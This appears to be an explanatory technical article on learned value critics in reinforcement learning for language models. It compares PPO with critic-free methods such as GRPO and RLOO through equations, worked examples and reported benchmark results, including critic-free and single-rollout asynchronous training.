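# Learned value critics in language-model reinforcement learning, and critics that reason before scoring

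## What a value critic does in language-model training

A value critic is a learned model that estimates, partway through a language model's answer, how likely the answer is to succeed. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a reward, and changes to earn more reward. Developers apply reinforcement learning to language models that have already learned to predict text, often using mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program can check the result. The reward for these tasks is usually a single number given at the end, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

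There may be tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes) between the prompt and the final score. An answer can go well for nine pages and fail on the tenth, and nobody can tell from its score of 0 where it failed. The credit assignment problem is working out which parts of a long effort contributed to its result, and a critic is the classical tool for it. If the critic's estimate of the chance of success drops from 60% to 10% across one paragraph, that paragraph is probably where things went wrong.

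Early reinforcement learning on language models relied on critics. Most training since then has instead compared several answers to the same prompt, largely because critics require a lot of compute and are often inaccurate. Whether to use a critic is now an open question again. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue for a new form of critic, while Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, conclude from more than 1,200 training runs that neither approach is best in every setting.

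### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes problems in terms of states, actions and rewards. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) lays out the usual way to apply these terms to text generation. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, and the next state is always the prefix with that token appended. The reward is 0 for every action except the last, which receives the reward R for the whole answer. The language model is the policy, also called the actor. Given a prefix, it assigns a probability to each possible next token and samples one.

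An action can be a single token, a reasoning step, or a block of thousands of tokens. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust the Critic More* that the same basic identities hold in each case.

The value of a prefix is the expected final reward if the current policy continues from there:

V(s) = E[ R | s ]

With a right-or-wrong reward, a prefix's value is the probability that the policy will reach a right answer from it. If the policy samples a thousand continuations from a prefix with value 0.6, about six hundred will end in a right answer. Value depends on both the prefix and the policy, so the same half-finished proof has a higher value when a stronger model finishes it, and its value shifts as training changes the policy. Value also differs from correctness. A prefix that contains a mistake can have a value well above zero, since the policy sometimes repairs the mistake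 later, and a flawless opening to a problem far beyond the model's ability has a value near zero.

In a made-up example, a model attempts an algebra problem in four steps. It sets up the right equation, rearranges it, discards a valid solution, and then states a wrong answer, for a reward of 0. Suppose the true values before the four steps are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. The policy succeeds half the time from the bare prompt. The correct set-up raises its chance of success to 0.6, the routine rearrangement leaves it there, and after the model discards the valid solution, only one continuation in ten recovers. Shan and colleagues report a similar real case, in which a critic's estimate is 0.6 after a correct opening and falls to 0.1 once the model has dismissed a valid solution.

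The advantage of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average from the same prefix. Because appending text involves no chance and only the end pays, the advantage reduces to a difference between two values:

A(s, a) = V(s followed by a) − V(s)

Here, a finished answer has the value R, so the true advantages in the example are +0.1, 0, −0.5 and −0.1. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured advantages on competition mathematics problems and found that most steps, like the second one above, had an advantage at or near zero. The useful signal comes from a few steps like the third.

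### Why subtracting a baseline costs nothing

Training adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so as to raise the expected reward. The gradient is the direction of steepest increase, and computing it directly would mean summing over every possible answer. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, retrace the standard way out. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which turns the impossible sum into an average over answers that the policy itself samples:

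∇E[R] = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ after prefix sₜ. The method samples an answer and raises the probability of every token in it in proportion to the reward. The resulting update is correct on average but very noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1, failed answers contribute nothing, and successful ones raise the probability of every token they contain, including mistakes.

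The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. Any baseline will do, including one that differs from prefix to prefix, provided it does not depend on the action it is weighing. For a fixed prefix, what the baseline contributes to the expected gradient is

E[ b ∇ log π(a | s) ] = b Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = b Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible actions sum to 1 whatever the parameters are. For example, suppose the policy chooses between two tokens, picking the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p is the only parameter. The first token contributes b/p and comes up a fraction p of the time, so it adds b to the average. The second contributes −b/(1 − p) and comes up a fraction 1 − p of the time, so it adds −b, and the average is 0. The argument would fail if b depended on the action, because b would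 then have to stay inside the sum. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves the general case, where the baseline may be any function of what came before the action.

A good baseline reduces noise in the gradient estimate by comparing each score with the usual outcome. A better outcome raises the probabilities of the actions that led to it, a worse one lowers them, and one that was nearly certain from the prefix hardly changes the policy. According to the same paper, weighting each action by its true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. The true advantage is unknown, so training methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

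### Baselines from a group of answers

The simplest estimate needs no critic. Sample G answers to the same prompt, score them all, and use their average reward as the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the best-known method of this kind, also divides by the spread of the rewards (the hat marks an estimate):

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R₁, …, R_G) / (standard deviation of R₁, …, R_G)

Every token of answer i receives this one number. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied to language models, averages only the other answers and skips the division:

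Âᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of all Rⱼ with j ≠ i) / (G − 1)

Leaving out the answer's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that answer's actions, so the proof above applies exactly. GRPO's mean includes that reward, but this does little harm because Rᵢ minus the full mean equals the RLOO advantage times (G − 1)/G, which shrinks the update slightly without changing its direction. GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters more. Wei and colleagues explain that it makes a prompt's weight depend on how much its rewards vary. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division. In every version, a group whose answers all succeed or all fail yields advantages of zero.

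Suppose the failed algebra answer came from a group of eight, four of which succeeded. The baseline is 0.5, and each of the four steps receives −0.5. (RLOO gives −0.57, because four of the other seven succeeded, and GRPO with division by the standard deviation gives −1.) Under all three methods, the sound set-up and the faulty third step receive the same penalty. Ahmadian and colleagues accept this and treat the whole answer as one action, on the grounds that only whole answers earn rewards. The group average estimates the value of the prompt alone, and the method applies it unchanged at every later prefix. Because the advantage depends entirely on comparison with the other answers, GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt than PPO runs, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

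### Advantages from a critic

A critic supplies a separate baseline for each prefix. It can also stand in for the reward itself, to a degree set by the parameter λ (lambda), which ranges from 0 to 1.

Let V now mean the critic's estimates, and set V of a finished answer to its actual reward R. The change across one step is

δₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method of the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, adds up these changes from the current step to the end of the answer and gives the later ones less weight:

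Âₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

The full formula has a discount factor for delayed rewards as well, which language-model training normally sets to 1.

At λ = 0 only the first term survives:

Âₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

At λ = 1 all the changes count equally, and the intermediate estimates cancel. For the first of four steps the sum is (V(s₂) − V(s₁)) + (V(s₃) − V(s₂)) + (V(s₄) − V(s₃)) + (R − V(s₄)), which leaves R − V(s₁). The same cancellation works from any step:

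Âₜ = R − V(sₜ)

With a perfectly accurate critic, the algebra answer comes out like this:

| Step | Value before the step | Group baseline of 0.5 | Critic, λ = 1 | Critic, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the equation | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| 2. Rearranges it | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3. Discards a valid solution | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 4. States a wrong answer | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

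Only λ = 0 singles out the third step. The λ = 1 column closely resembles the group baseline, and Wen and colleagues class GRPO as a λ = 1 method with one baseline shared by the whole answer. Intermediate settings can give results closer to one end than the value of λ suggests. At λ = 0.95, roughly the setting Wen and colleagues give for PPO training on human feedback, the four steps receive −0.44, −0.57, −0.60 and −0.10.

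With λ = 1, credit is still correct on average. The critic is then only a baseline, so even bad estimates leave the expected gradient unchanged, as proved above. The critic's only use is to reduce noise. In the example, 60% of the answers that begin with the first step succeed and give it 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, while the other 40% fail and give it −0.5. The average is +0.1, which is the true advantage. But a reward that is 1 with probability 0.6 has a standard deviation of about 0.49, nearly five times that advantage. Averaging about 24 answers with the same prefix would reduce the noise to the size of the advantage, but two sampled answers rarely share a prefix beyond the first few words.

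Setting λ = 0 removes that noise by using the critic's next estimate in place of the final reward, which is called bootstrapping. It also allows an update before the answer is finished, but it introduces bias. Suppose the critic misses the error in the third step and estimates the value before the fourth step at 0.6 when the true value is 0.1. The λ = 0 advantages become +0.1, 0, 0 and −0.6. The third step receives no correction, and the fourth, which only wrote down the consequence of the error, receives the whole penalty. More samples do not help, because the critic's error repeats in every one. With the same faulty critic, λ = 1 gives advantages of −0.5, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6, which are noisier than with λ = 0 but still right on average.

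The GAE paper treats bias as more dangerous than variance because bias can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data. In the paper's simulated control tasks, λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best. For a language model, the better the critic is, the lower one can safely set λ.

### How the estimate enters training

Most current methods put the advantage to work through some form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. PPO takes several update steps on each batch of samples, so the policy drifts away from the version that produced them. The method measures the drift, action by action, with the ratio of new to old probability,

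ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

and maximises the average of

min( ρₜ Âₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ )

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. At that setting, the objective gains nothing further from raising the probability of a token with positive advantage by more than 20%, or from lowering the probability of a token with negative advantage by more than 20%. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms keeps the full penalty when an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it. GRPO uses the same clipped objective and changes only how the advantage is computed.

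PPO trains the critic alongside the policy by minimizing the mean squared error between the critic's estimates and a target. In language-model training, the target is commonly the final reward repeated at every position, so it is all 0s for a failed answer and all 1s for a successful one. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, stress that positions with the same target can have different values. The critic has to use the 0s and 1s from many different answers to estimate values like 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 at successive positions in one answer.

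The critic is usually a language model too. A scalar critic has a small output layer in place of the text output and returns one number per prefix in a single forward pass (one run of the text through the network). A generative critic keeps the text output and writes out its reasoning before it gives its estimate.

### Checking a critic against Monte Carlo values

No one can observe the true value of a prefix, but text makes it unusually easy to approximate. Few reinforcement-learning environments allow a restart from an arbitrary midpoint. With a language model it is enough to feed the prefix back in, let the current policy write K independent continuations, and average their rewards:

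V_MC(s) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

The result is a Monte Carlo value. With a right-or-wrong reward, it is the share of continuations that succeed. It is unbiased for any number of continuations K and involves no learned critic, so its only error is sampling noise, with variance V(1 − V)/K. Kazemnejad and colleagues used 256 continuations per step as their ground truth, which keeps the standard error to at most about 0.03, and they counted an estimate as correct if it fell within 0.05 of that reference.

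Comparing a critic's predictions with the individual rewards collected during training would be a far weaker test. At a prefix whose true value is 0.6, a perfect critic has an average squared error of 0.24 against rewards of 0 or 1, and a critic that always predicts 0.5 has an error of 0.25, so the two are almost indistinguishable. Measured against the true value, their errors are 0 and 0.01, which are easy to tell apart. Li and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo values to distinguish a critic that fits single outcomes from one that tracks the policy's actual chance of success.

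These reference values hold only for the policy that generated the continuations, so they go out of date as training proceeds. They also take a lot of compute, since checking the four prefixes of the algebra answer with 256 continuations each would require 1,024 further samples. Kazemnejad and colleagues use Monte Carlo values in place of a critic during training, but with only nine continuations per step. At a value of 0.5, that gives a standard error of about 0.17, which is larger than the first step's advantage in the example. However, the errors are unbiased and tend to average out over many updates.

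## Why most training dropped the critic, and when that costs accuracy

The first large-scale reinforcement learning on language models aimed at human preferences rather than right answers. Researchers asked people to compare pairs of answers and trained a reward model to predict which one people would prefer. They then used PPO to train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. Shen and colleagues trace this approach from early work on text continuation and summarization to the instruction-following assistants of 2022. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates its first use at scale to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model.

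PPO came with a critic, usually about as large as the policy. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory at once: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model, a frozen copy of the original policy that keeps training from drifting too far. A frozen model needs memory only for its weights, while a model in training also needs room for its gradients and the optimizer's statistics on every parameter. In a common setup, a model in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter and a frozen one takes 2. Four models of 7 billion parameters each would then take about 252 gigabytes, and removing the critic would free 112 of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, also puts the saving at close to half of a run's memory. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as going from three copies of the language model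 to two, which understates the saving because the critic is one of only two models in training.

### The case for doing without

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. The paper drops the critic because it takes memory and compute and is hard to train, since the reward usually arrives only at the last token but the critic has to be accurate at every token. *DeepSeekMath* also notes that reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same question, so a baseline that compares such answers suits them well.

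DeepSeek trained the model on about 144,000 questions, with 64 sampled answers per question and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. It scored 88.2% on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark, ahead of all open models of up to 70 billion parameters at the time. These results show that training can work without a critic, but a critic might still have improved them. *DeepSeekMath* says that one score per answer may not be enough for complex mathematics. The paper also tests a version of GRPO in which a separate model scores each reasoning step, and each token receives the sum of the normalized scores from its step onward. This version gives different credit to different parts of an answer, but it needs an additional model, as PPO does.

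In the same month, Ahmadian and colleagues argued for simpler methods than PPO, which is sensitive to its settings and takes specialist knowledge to tune. They also questioned whether language models need the main benefit of a critic, which is less noisy gradients. A pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each position, so they expected its gradients to be much less noisy than those of a policy that starts from random parameters. To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on dialogue data at four settings of λ. Reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell at each lower setting (0.95, 0.5 and 0). Across their datasets and models, plain policy-gradient training, which kept a learned baseline but did not bootstrap from it, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, which is how often a judge prefers one model's answers. RLOO, which has no critic, also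 beat PPO on every dataset and model.

The λ experiment and the plain method's lead over PPO are not evidence against every use of a critic. PPO at λ = 1 and the plain method both still had a learned baseline, so their results suggest that bootstrapping caused the harm, rather than the critic itself. The tasks were also chat replies and short summaries, where a single score covers far fewer decisions than in a long mathematical argument.

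*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied GRPO to long reasoning. For its first model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per training step, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, later raised to 65,536. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The paper's supplement repeats the argument about memory and compute, and adds that the final reward is hard to predict from a partial answer because a model that reasons at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier.

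Revision makes the critic's task harder but not impossible, because a prefix's value already accounts for later repairs. To estimate that value, the critic has to determine whether the text contains a mistake and estimate how often this policy would detect it.

The supplement also compares PPO and GRPO directly on MATH, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but came close at λ = 1, probably because the answers are long. At λ = 0.95 the weight of the final reward shrinks by 5% per token, so it is only about 0.6% for a token 100 positions before the end, and the critic's estimates determine the rest. Since well-tuned PPO was nearly as accurate in DeepSeek's own test, the main advantage DeepSeek can claim for GRPO is that it avoids the work of training a critic and tuning PPO. The two methods also keep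 the policy near the reference model in different ways. PPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token, which according to the paper may discourage long answers, while GRPO puts the penalty in the training objective. This difference is unrelated to critics but could affect comparisons between the two methods.

### Would a perfect critic discourage exploration?

The report on Moonshot AI's model Kimi k1.5 (2025) argued that even a perfect critic may discourage useful exploration. An error lowers the chance of success, so an accurate critic gives the step that contains it a negative advantage. But a model has to make some mistakes to learn how to recover from them.

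A small example suggests that the group baseline has the same effect on average as a critic. Suppose the policy, continuing from some prefix, is equally likely to take a sound step, after which 80% of continuations succeed, or a flawed step, after which 40% do. The value of the prefix is then 0.6, so a perfect critic with λ = 0 gives the sound step +0.2 and the flawed step −0.2. With a group baseline of 0.5, each success gets +0.5 and each failure −0.5, so the sound step averages +0.3 and the flawed step −0.1. The gap between the steps is 0.4 in both cases. When there are only two steps to choose from, this gap alone determines how fast training moves probability from one to the other.

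The methods differ in how they treat a single answer that takes the flawed step and then recovers. The group baseline rewards every step, including the error. The critic penalizes the error and gives the recovery a total credit of +0.6, because the chance of success rises from 0.4 to 1. A perfect critic therefore reinforces recovery more directly. The group baseline's noisier updates might still keep the model exploring for longer in practice, and an argument about averages cannot rule that out.

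### What the group costs

After DeepSeek-R1, most open-source developers stopped using critics. Wei and colleagues report that developers cited lower memory use, simpler code and the unreliability of critics' value estimates. In exchange, GRPO needs more answers to each prompt. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers were generating several answers per prompt anyway, but under a fixed budget every additional answer to one prompt leaves fewer for other prompts.

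Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, put this trade-off into a formula. Let N be the total number of answers in a batch and G the number of answers per prompt, so that the batch covers N/G prompts. For the RLOO form of the baseline, the mean squared error of the gradient estimate is

MSE = (1/N) · [ c₁G + c₂ + c₃/(G − 1) ]

Here c₁ measures how much the true gradient varies from prompt to prompt, and c₂ is the noise that would remain within each prompt even with a perfect baseline. The last term is the additional noise from estimating the baseline with only G − 1 other answers. A larger group improves the baseline but reduces the variety of prompts, and the error is smallest at

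G* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁)

If c₃ is 225 times c₁, for instance, the best group size is 16.

The formula also suggests that a critic with a perfect estimate of each prompt's value would remove the last term. The remaining error would then be smallest at G = 1, when each answer is to a different prompt. This agrees with measurements by Wei and colleagues, in which the accuracy of PPO's gradient either barely changed with group size or was best with small groups.

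### When a group baseline is good enough

Wei and colleagues tested when a critic is worth having by training models with PPO and GRPO under the same policy objective and varying the batch size, the number of answers per policy update. They judged a gradient estimate by its direction because common optimizers rescale the gradient, so its length matters little.

Two numbers describe each method. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true gradient, so it is 1 for a method that points the right way on average and lower for one whose bias turns the direction. The noise scale ν (nu) is the variance of the gradient from a single answer, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of B answers, the expected cosine between the batch gradient and the true gradient is approximately

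c / √(1 + ν/B)

The formula divides the batch gradient's average component along the true gradient by the batch gradient's typical length. That component averages c times the length of the average gradient, whatever the batch size. Noise makes the batch gradient longer, but averaging B answers divides the variance by B, so the typical length is √(1 + ν/B) times that of the average gradient. A larger batch shrinks ν/B, but it cannot raise the cosine above c.

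Suppose, with invented numbers, that PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 0.95 and ν = 400. The expected cosines are then:

| Batch size | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 631 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 4,096 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Setting the two expressions equal gives the batch size at which the methods cross:

B* = (c²_PPO · ν_GRPO − c²_GRPO · ν_PPO) / (c²_GRPO − c²_PPO)

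In the example, this size is (256 − 90.25) / 0.2625, or about 631. Below it, PPO's lower noise outweighs GRPO's better direction, and above it the reverse is true.

Whether GRPO overtakes PPO as batches grow depends on the critic's bias. At λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline and does not change the average gradient direction. PPO would then lead at small batches if the critic is accurate enough to reduce noise, and the gap would close as batches grow. GRPO can overtake PPO only if bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic has biased the direction of PPO's average gradient.

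Wei and colleagues checked the formula on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum (swinging up a pole) and HalfCheetah (making a jointed figure run). The networks in these tasks are small enough that they could compute a precise reference gradient, using about two million attempts per measurement. The formula's median error was 0.015 in Pendulum and 0.003 in HalfCheetah. In HalfCheetah, PPO had lower alignment than GRPO at every checkpoint from update 500 onward, and lower noise in 66 of 90 comparisons. So a critic usually makes the gradient less noisy but its direction somewhat less accurate.

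That reduction in variance is more valuable in longer tasks. The basic gradient estimate multiplies one final reward by a sum with one term per action. Each term averages to zero given the preceding steps, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. If the reward never exceeds 1, the variance of the estimate can therefore grow in proportion to the number of actions. In HalfCheetah, GRPO's measured noise scale rose from 144 for tasks of 5 actions to 4,032 for tasks of 200. In Pendulum, with heavy bootstrapping, GRPO led only at batch sizes of at least 4 for tasks of 5 actions, 256 for 25 actions, and 65,536 for 200.

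### Results with language models

Of the more than 1,200 training runs, 96 used language models. One set trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. The other trained Qwen3.5-4B as a terminal agent, which completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Each attempt could use up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens.

For PPO, the experimenters adjusted λ to the length H of each answer:

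λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

With this rule, α sets how much the first token's advantage depends on the final reward, regardless of answer length. For long answers, the final reward's share is about 0.005% at α = 0.1, 14% at α = 0.5 and 51% at α = 1.5, and the critic's later estimates supply the rest. For example, a 4,000-token answer at α = 0.5 has λ = 0.9995.

The table gives average test scores in percent, over five benchmarks for mathematics and two for terminal agents.

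| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
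| Terminal agents | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal agents | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal agents | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best PPO setting beat GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 points at 16. At batch sizes of 1,024 and above, GRPO tied with the two PPO settings that bootstrapped lightly and beat the one that relied most on its critic. PPO's lead was larger for terminal agents, reaching 5.9 points at a batch size of 512, but it disappeared at 2,048, where all three methods scored within 0.6 points of each other.

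These figures help explain why dropping the critic seemed harmless. DeepSeek used batches of 1,024 answers for *DeepSeekMath* and 512 for R1-Zero, and in the mathematics runs PPO's lead was small or gone at such sizes. The comparison is loose because R1-Zero's answers could be at least eight times as long as those in the experiment, and on longer tasks PPO keeps its lead up to larger batch sizes.

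PPO also uses more compute than GRPO for a batch of the same size, because it has to train the critic too. For terminal agents, however, PPO reached similar scores with less compute when budgets were small. With a batch size of 128 and α = 0.5, PPO scored 33.8% using about 91 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), while GRPO needed a batch size of 512 and about 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9%. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of preliminary critic training, which was shared by all the terminal-agent runs with PPO. Adding all 50 to this run would bring its total to about 141, still less than half of GRPO's. At a batch size of 2,048, by contrast, GRPO matched both PPO settings with 18% to 29% less compute.

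The agent results rest on one training run per setting. Their error bars come from repeated tests of the same trained model, so they do not show how much a second run might differ. The critics also received information hidden from the policy. In mathematics this was the reference answer and a solution, and for agents it was the grading tests and the target state of the computer. When the mathematics critic was trained without this information, the policy's benchmark average changed by no more than 0.3 points. Wei and colleagues did not run this check for agents, where PPO's lead was largest. Both models are small by current standards. Every run within a setting had the same number of updates, so the experiments do not show whether GRPO with small batches could have caught up by using the same compute for more updates.

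### Tasks where sampling a group is awkward

Agent training adds a practical problem, because one attempt at a software task may take minutes and another an hour. If training waits for the whole batch, much of the hardware sits idle until the slowest attempt ends. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by updating the policy while other attempts are still running. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on making such systems faster, reports that industrial developers increasingly train this way. In its experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model on software tasks, generating the attempts took 81.8% of the total time, even with four times as many GPUs for generation as for training.

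GRPO brings back part of the wait, because it cannot compute any advantages for a group until the group's last attempt is finished. By then, the early attempts may be several policy updates out of date. Some settings never provide a group. For example, a live user usually responds to only one answer.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) propose SAO for these conditions in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. SAO makes one attempt per prompt, trains on it as soon as it finishes, and uses a critic to provide the baseline. The critic first trains on a large set of examples, then receives two updates for every policy update. Its attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another, stay fixed because training them made its gradients unstable. The advantage calculation skips text that the policy did not write, such as program output,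 by connecting the end of one action directly to the start of the next. SAO also excludes from training any token whose probability has changed too much since the policy wrote it.

Hou and colleagues tested SAO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, with a batch size of 128. GRPO used the same batch size, with eight attempts at each of 16 prompts. Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and VAPO, an earlier method with a critic, collapsed after about 90. Adding SAO's rule for ignoring tokens made GRPO stable, so its collapse is weak evidence about critics. The fair comparison is with this stabilized GRPO, which SAO beat by 3.8 to 4.3 points on four mathematics benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, SAO scored 29.8% and the stabilized GRPO scored 27.0%.

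Further runs on two of the mathematics benchmarks show how much depends on the way the critic is trained (accuracy in percent):

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.4 | 53.3 |
| Running average of past rewards, no critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |
| GRPO, stabilized | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| SAO with one critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| SAO with all critic layers in training | 90.6 | 74.5 |
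| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |

Removing either of the two changes to critic training puts SAO behind GRPO on one of the benchmarks. With one attempt per prompt, replacing the critic with a running average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt barely improved on the starting model. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so SAO's 3.8-point lead over GRPO there amounts to about one problem. The batch size of 128 is also in the range where Wei and colleagues found critics ahead on agent tasks, and the results do not show whether SAO would keep its lead with much larger batches.

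A second experiment simulated learning from users whose tastes change. The reward favored one writing style at a time and switched styles twice, with one answer per prompt. SAO adapted quickly after each switch. A baseline computed from the last 128 rewards adapted more slowly because it still reflected the old preference for a while.

### How common critics are in late 2026

Yang and colleagues surveyed published work in June 2026 and found that critic-free methods still dominate and that bootstrapping from a critic remains largely unexplored for language models. *What Broke & Why*, from November, uses GRPO in nearly all its runs. DeepSeek, one of the model developers that state their method, used GRPO for R1 and, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for V2 and V3.

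GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, is an exception. Hou and colleagues report that its developers used SAO for the agent part of its training. *Li²SAO* (2026) continues research on the method by applying asynchronous training with a critic to software agents that may take up to 300 turns per task. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish such details, so how often they train with critics is unknown.

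## Errors from the critic's starting point and training targets

When researchers first applied PPO to long mathematical reasoning, training often failed soon after it began, with answers becoming much shorter and accuracy falling. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) traced this to two practices carried over from training on human preferences, starting the critic from a reward model and setting λ to 0.95. (CoT is short for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) Both practices cause errors in the critic's value estimates for unfinished answers.

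### A critic that undervalues unfinished answers

A reward model and a critic both read text and output one number, but a reward model learns to score an answer only at its last token. Its training doesn't determine its output at earlier positions, and in practice it gives lower scores to less complete text. A critic should instead estimate the policy's chance of success, however incomplete the text is.

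Yuan and colleagues trace the collapse to the critic's estimates, which start low and rise as the answer grows, even if the chance of success stays the same. Each change δₜ is therefore too high, and GAE adds up these changes, which biases the tokens' advantages upward. When the team plotted advantages by position, the bias was largest for the earliest tokens. Training therefore favors early tokens over late ones, answers shorten, and the model no longer writes the reasoning that hard problems need. Short answers earned no extra reward, because a program checked only the final result.

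The critic's errors distort the expected update through its estimates for the prefixes after a token, because those errors can depend on what the policy chose to write. An error in the estimate for the prefix before the token only makes the baseline worse, which leaves the expected update unchanged. Suppose a policy has a tentative answer and is equally likely to state it at once or check it first. Stating it at once succeeds 50% of the time, and checking first succeeds 70% of the time. A critic that undervalues incomplete text might estimate the value as 0.5 after the first choice and 0.3 after the second. With λ = 0, stating the answer then gets 0.2 more credit than checking it, when it should get 0.2 less, and over many updates the policy stops checking its work.

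### A final reward that fades with distance

At λ = 0.95, the final reward does little to correct such errors, because its weight 1,000 tokens before the end is about 5 × 10⁻²³.

The same fading can spoil the critic's own training. The critic's target is the final reward at every position only if λ = 1. With a lower λ, the usual target is

Âₜ + V(sₜ) = (1 − λ) [ V(sₜ₊₁) + λ V(sₜ₊₂) + λ² V(sₜ₊₃) + … ] + λⁿ R

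where n is the number of tokens after the current one. At λ = 0.95, the critic's own estimates for the next 60 tokens make up about 95% of the target. Far from the end, the critic is learning to agree with itself.

Real outcomes first correct the estimates near the end of the answer. The correction then moves back by roughly 1/(1 − λ) tokens, or 20, each time the critic fits a new set of targets. At that rate, it would take about 400 rounds to reach the start of an 8,000-token answer, and the policy changes in the meantime. It may take fewer rounds, because training the network on one position also changes its estimates at others. Still, errors from the reward model can last long enough to shorten the answers.

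### Pretraining the critic and giving it its own λ

Yuan and colleagues' method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two repairs. The first is to pretrain the critic. The developer freezes the policy, samples answers from it, and trains the critic on their final rewards until its accuracy levels off. Only then does the policy start to learn. A common measure of the critic's progress is

explained variance = 1 − Var(target − estimate) / Var(target)

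A critic that always gives the same estimate scores 0, and a worse critic scores below 0. Even a perfect critic usually scores below 1, because the outcome of an unfinished answer depends partly on chance.

During pretraining, the critic's error fell quickly at first, as it learned the range of the rewards, and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues think that during the slower phase it learned which tokens help. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy on AIME problems was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suggest that the longest pretraining led to overfitting.

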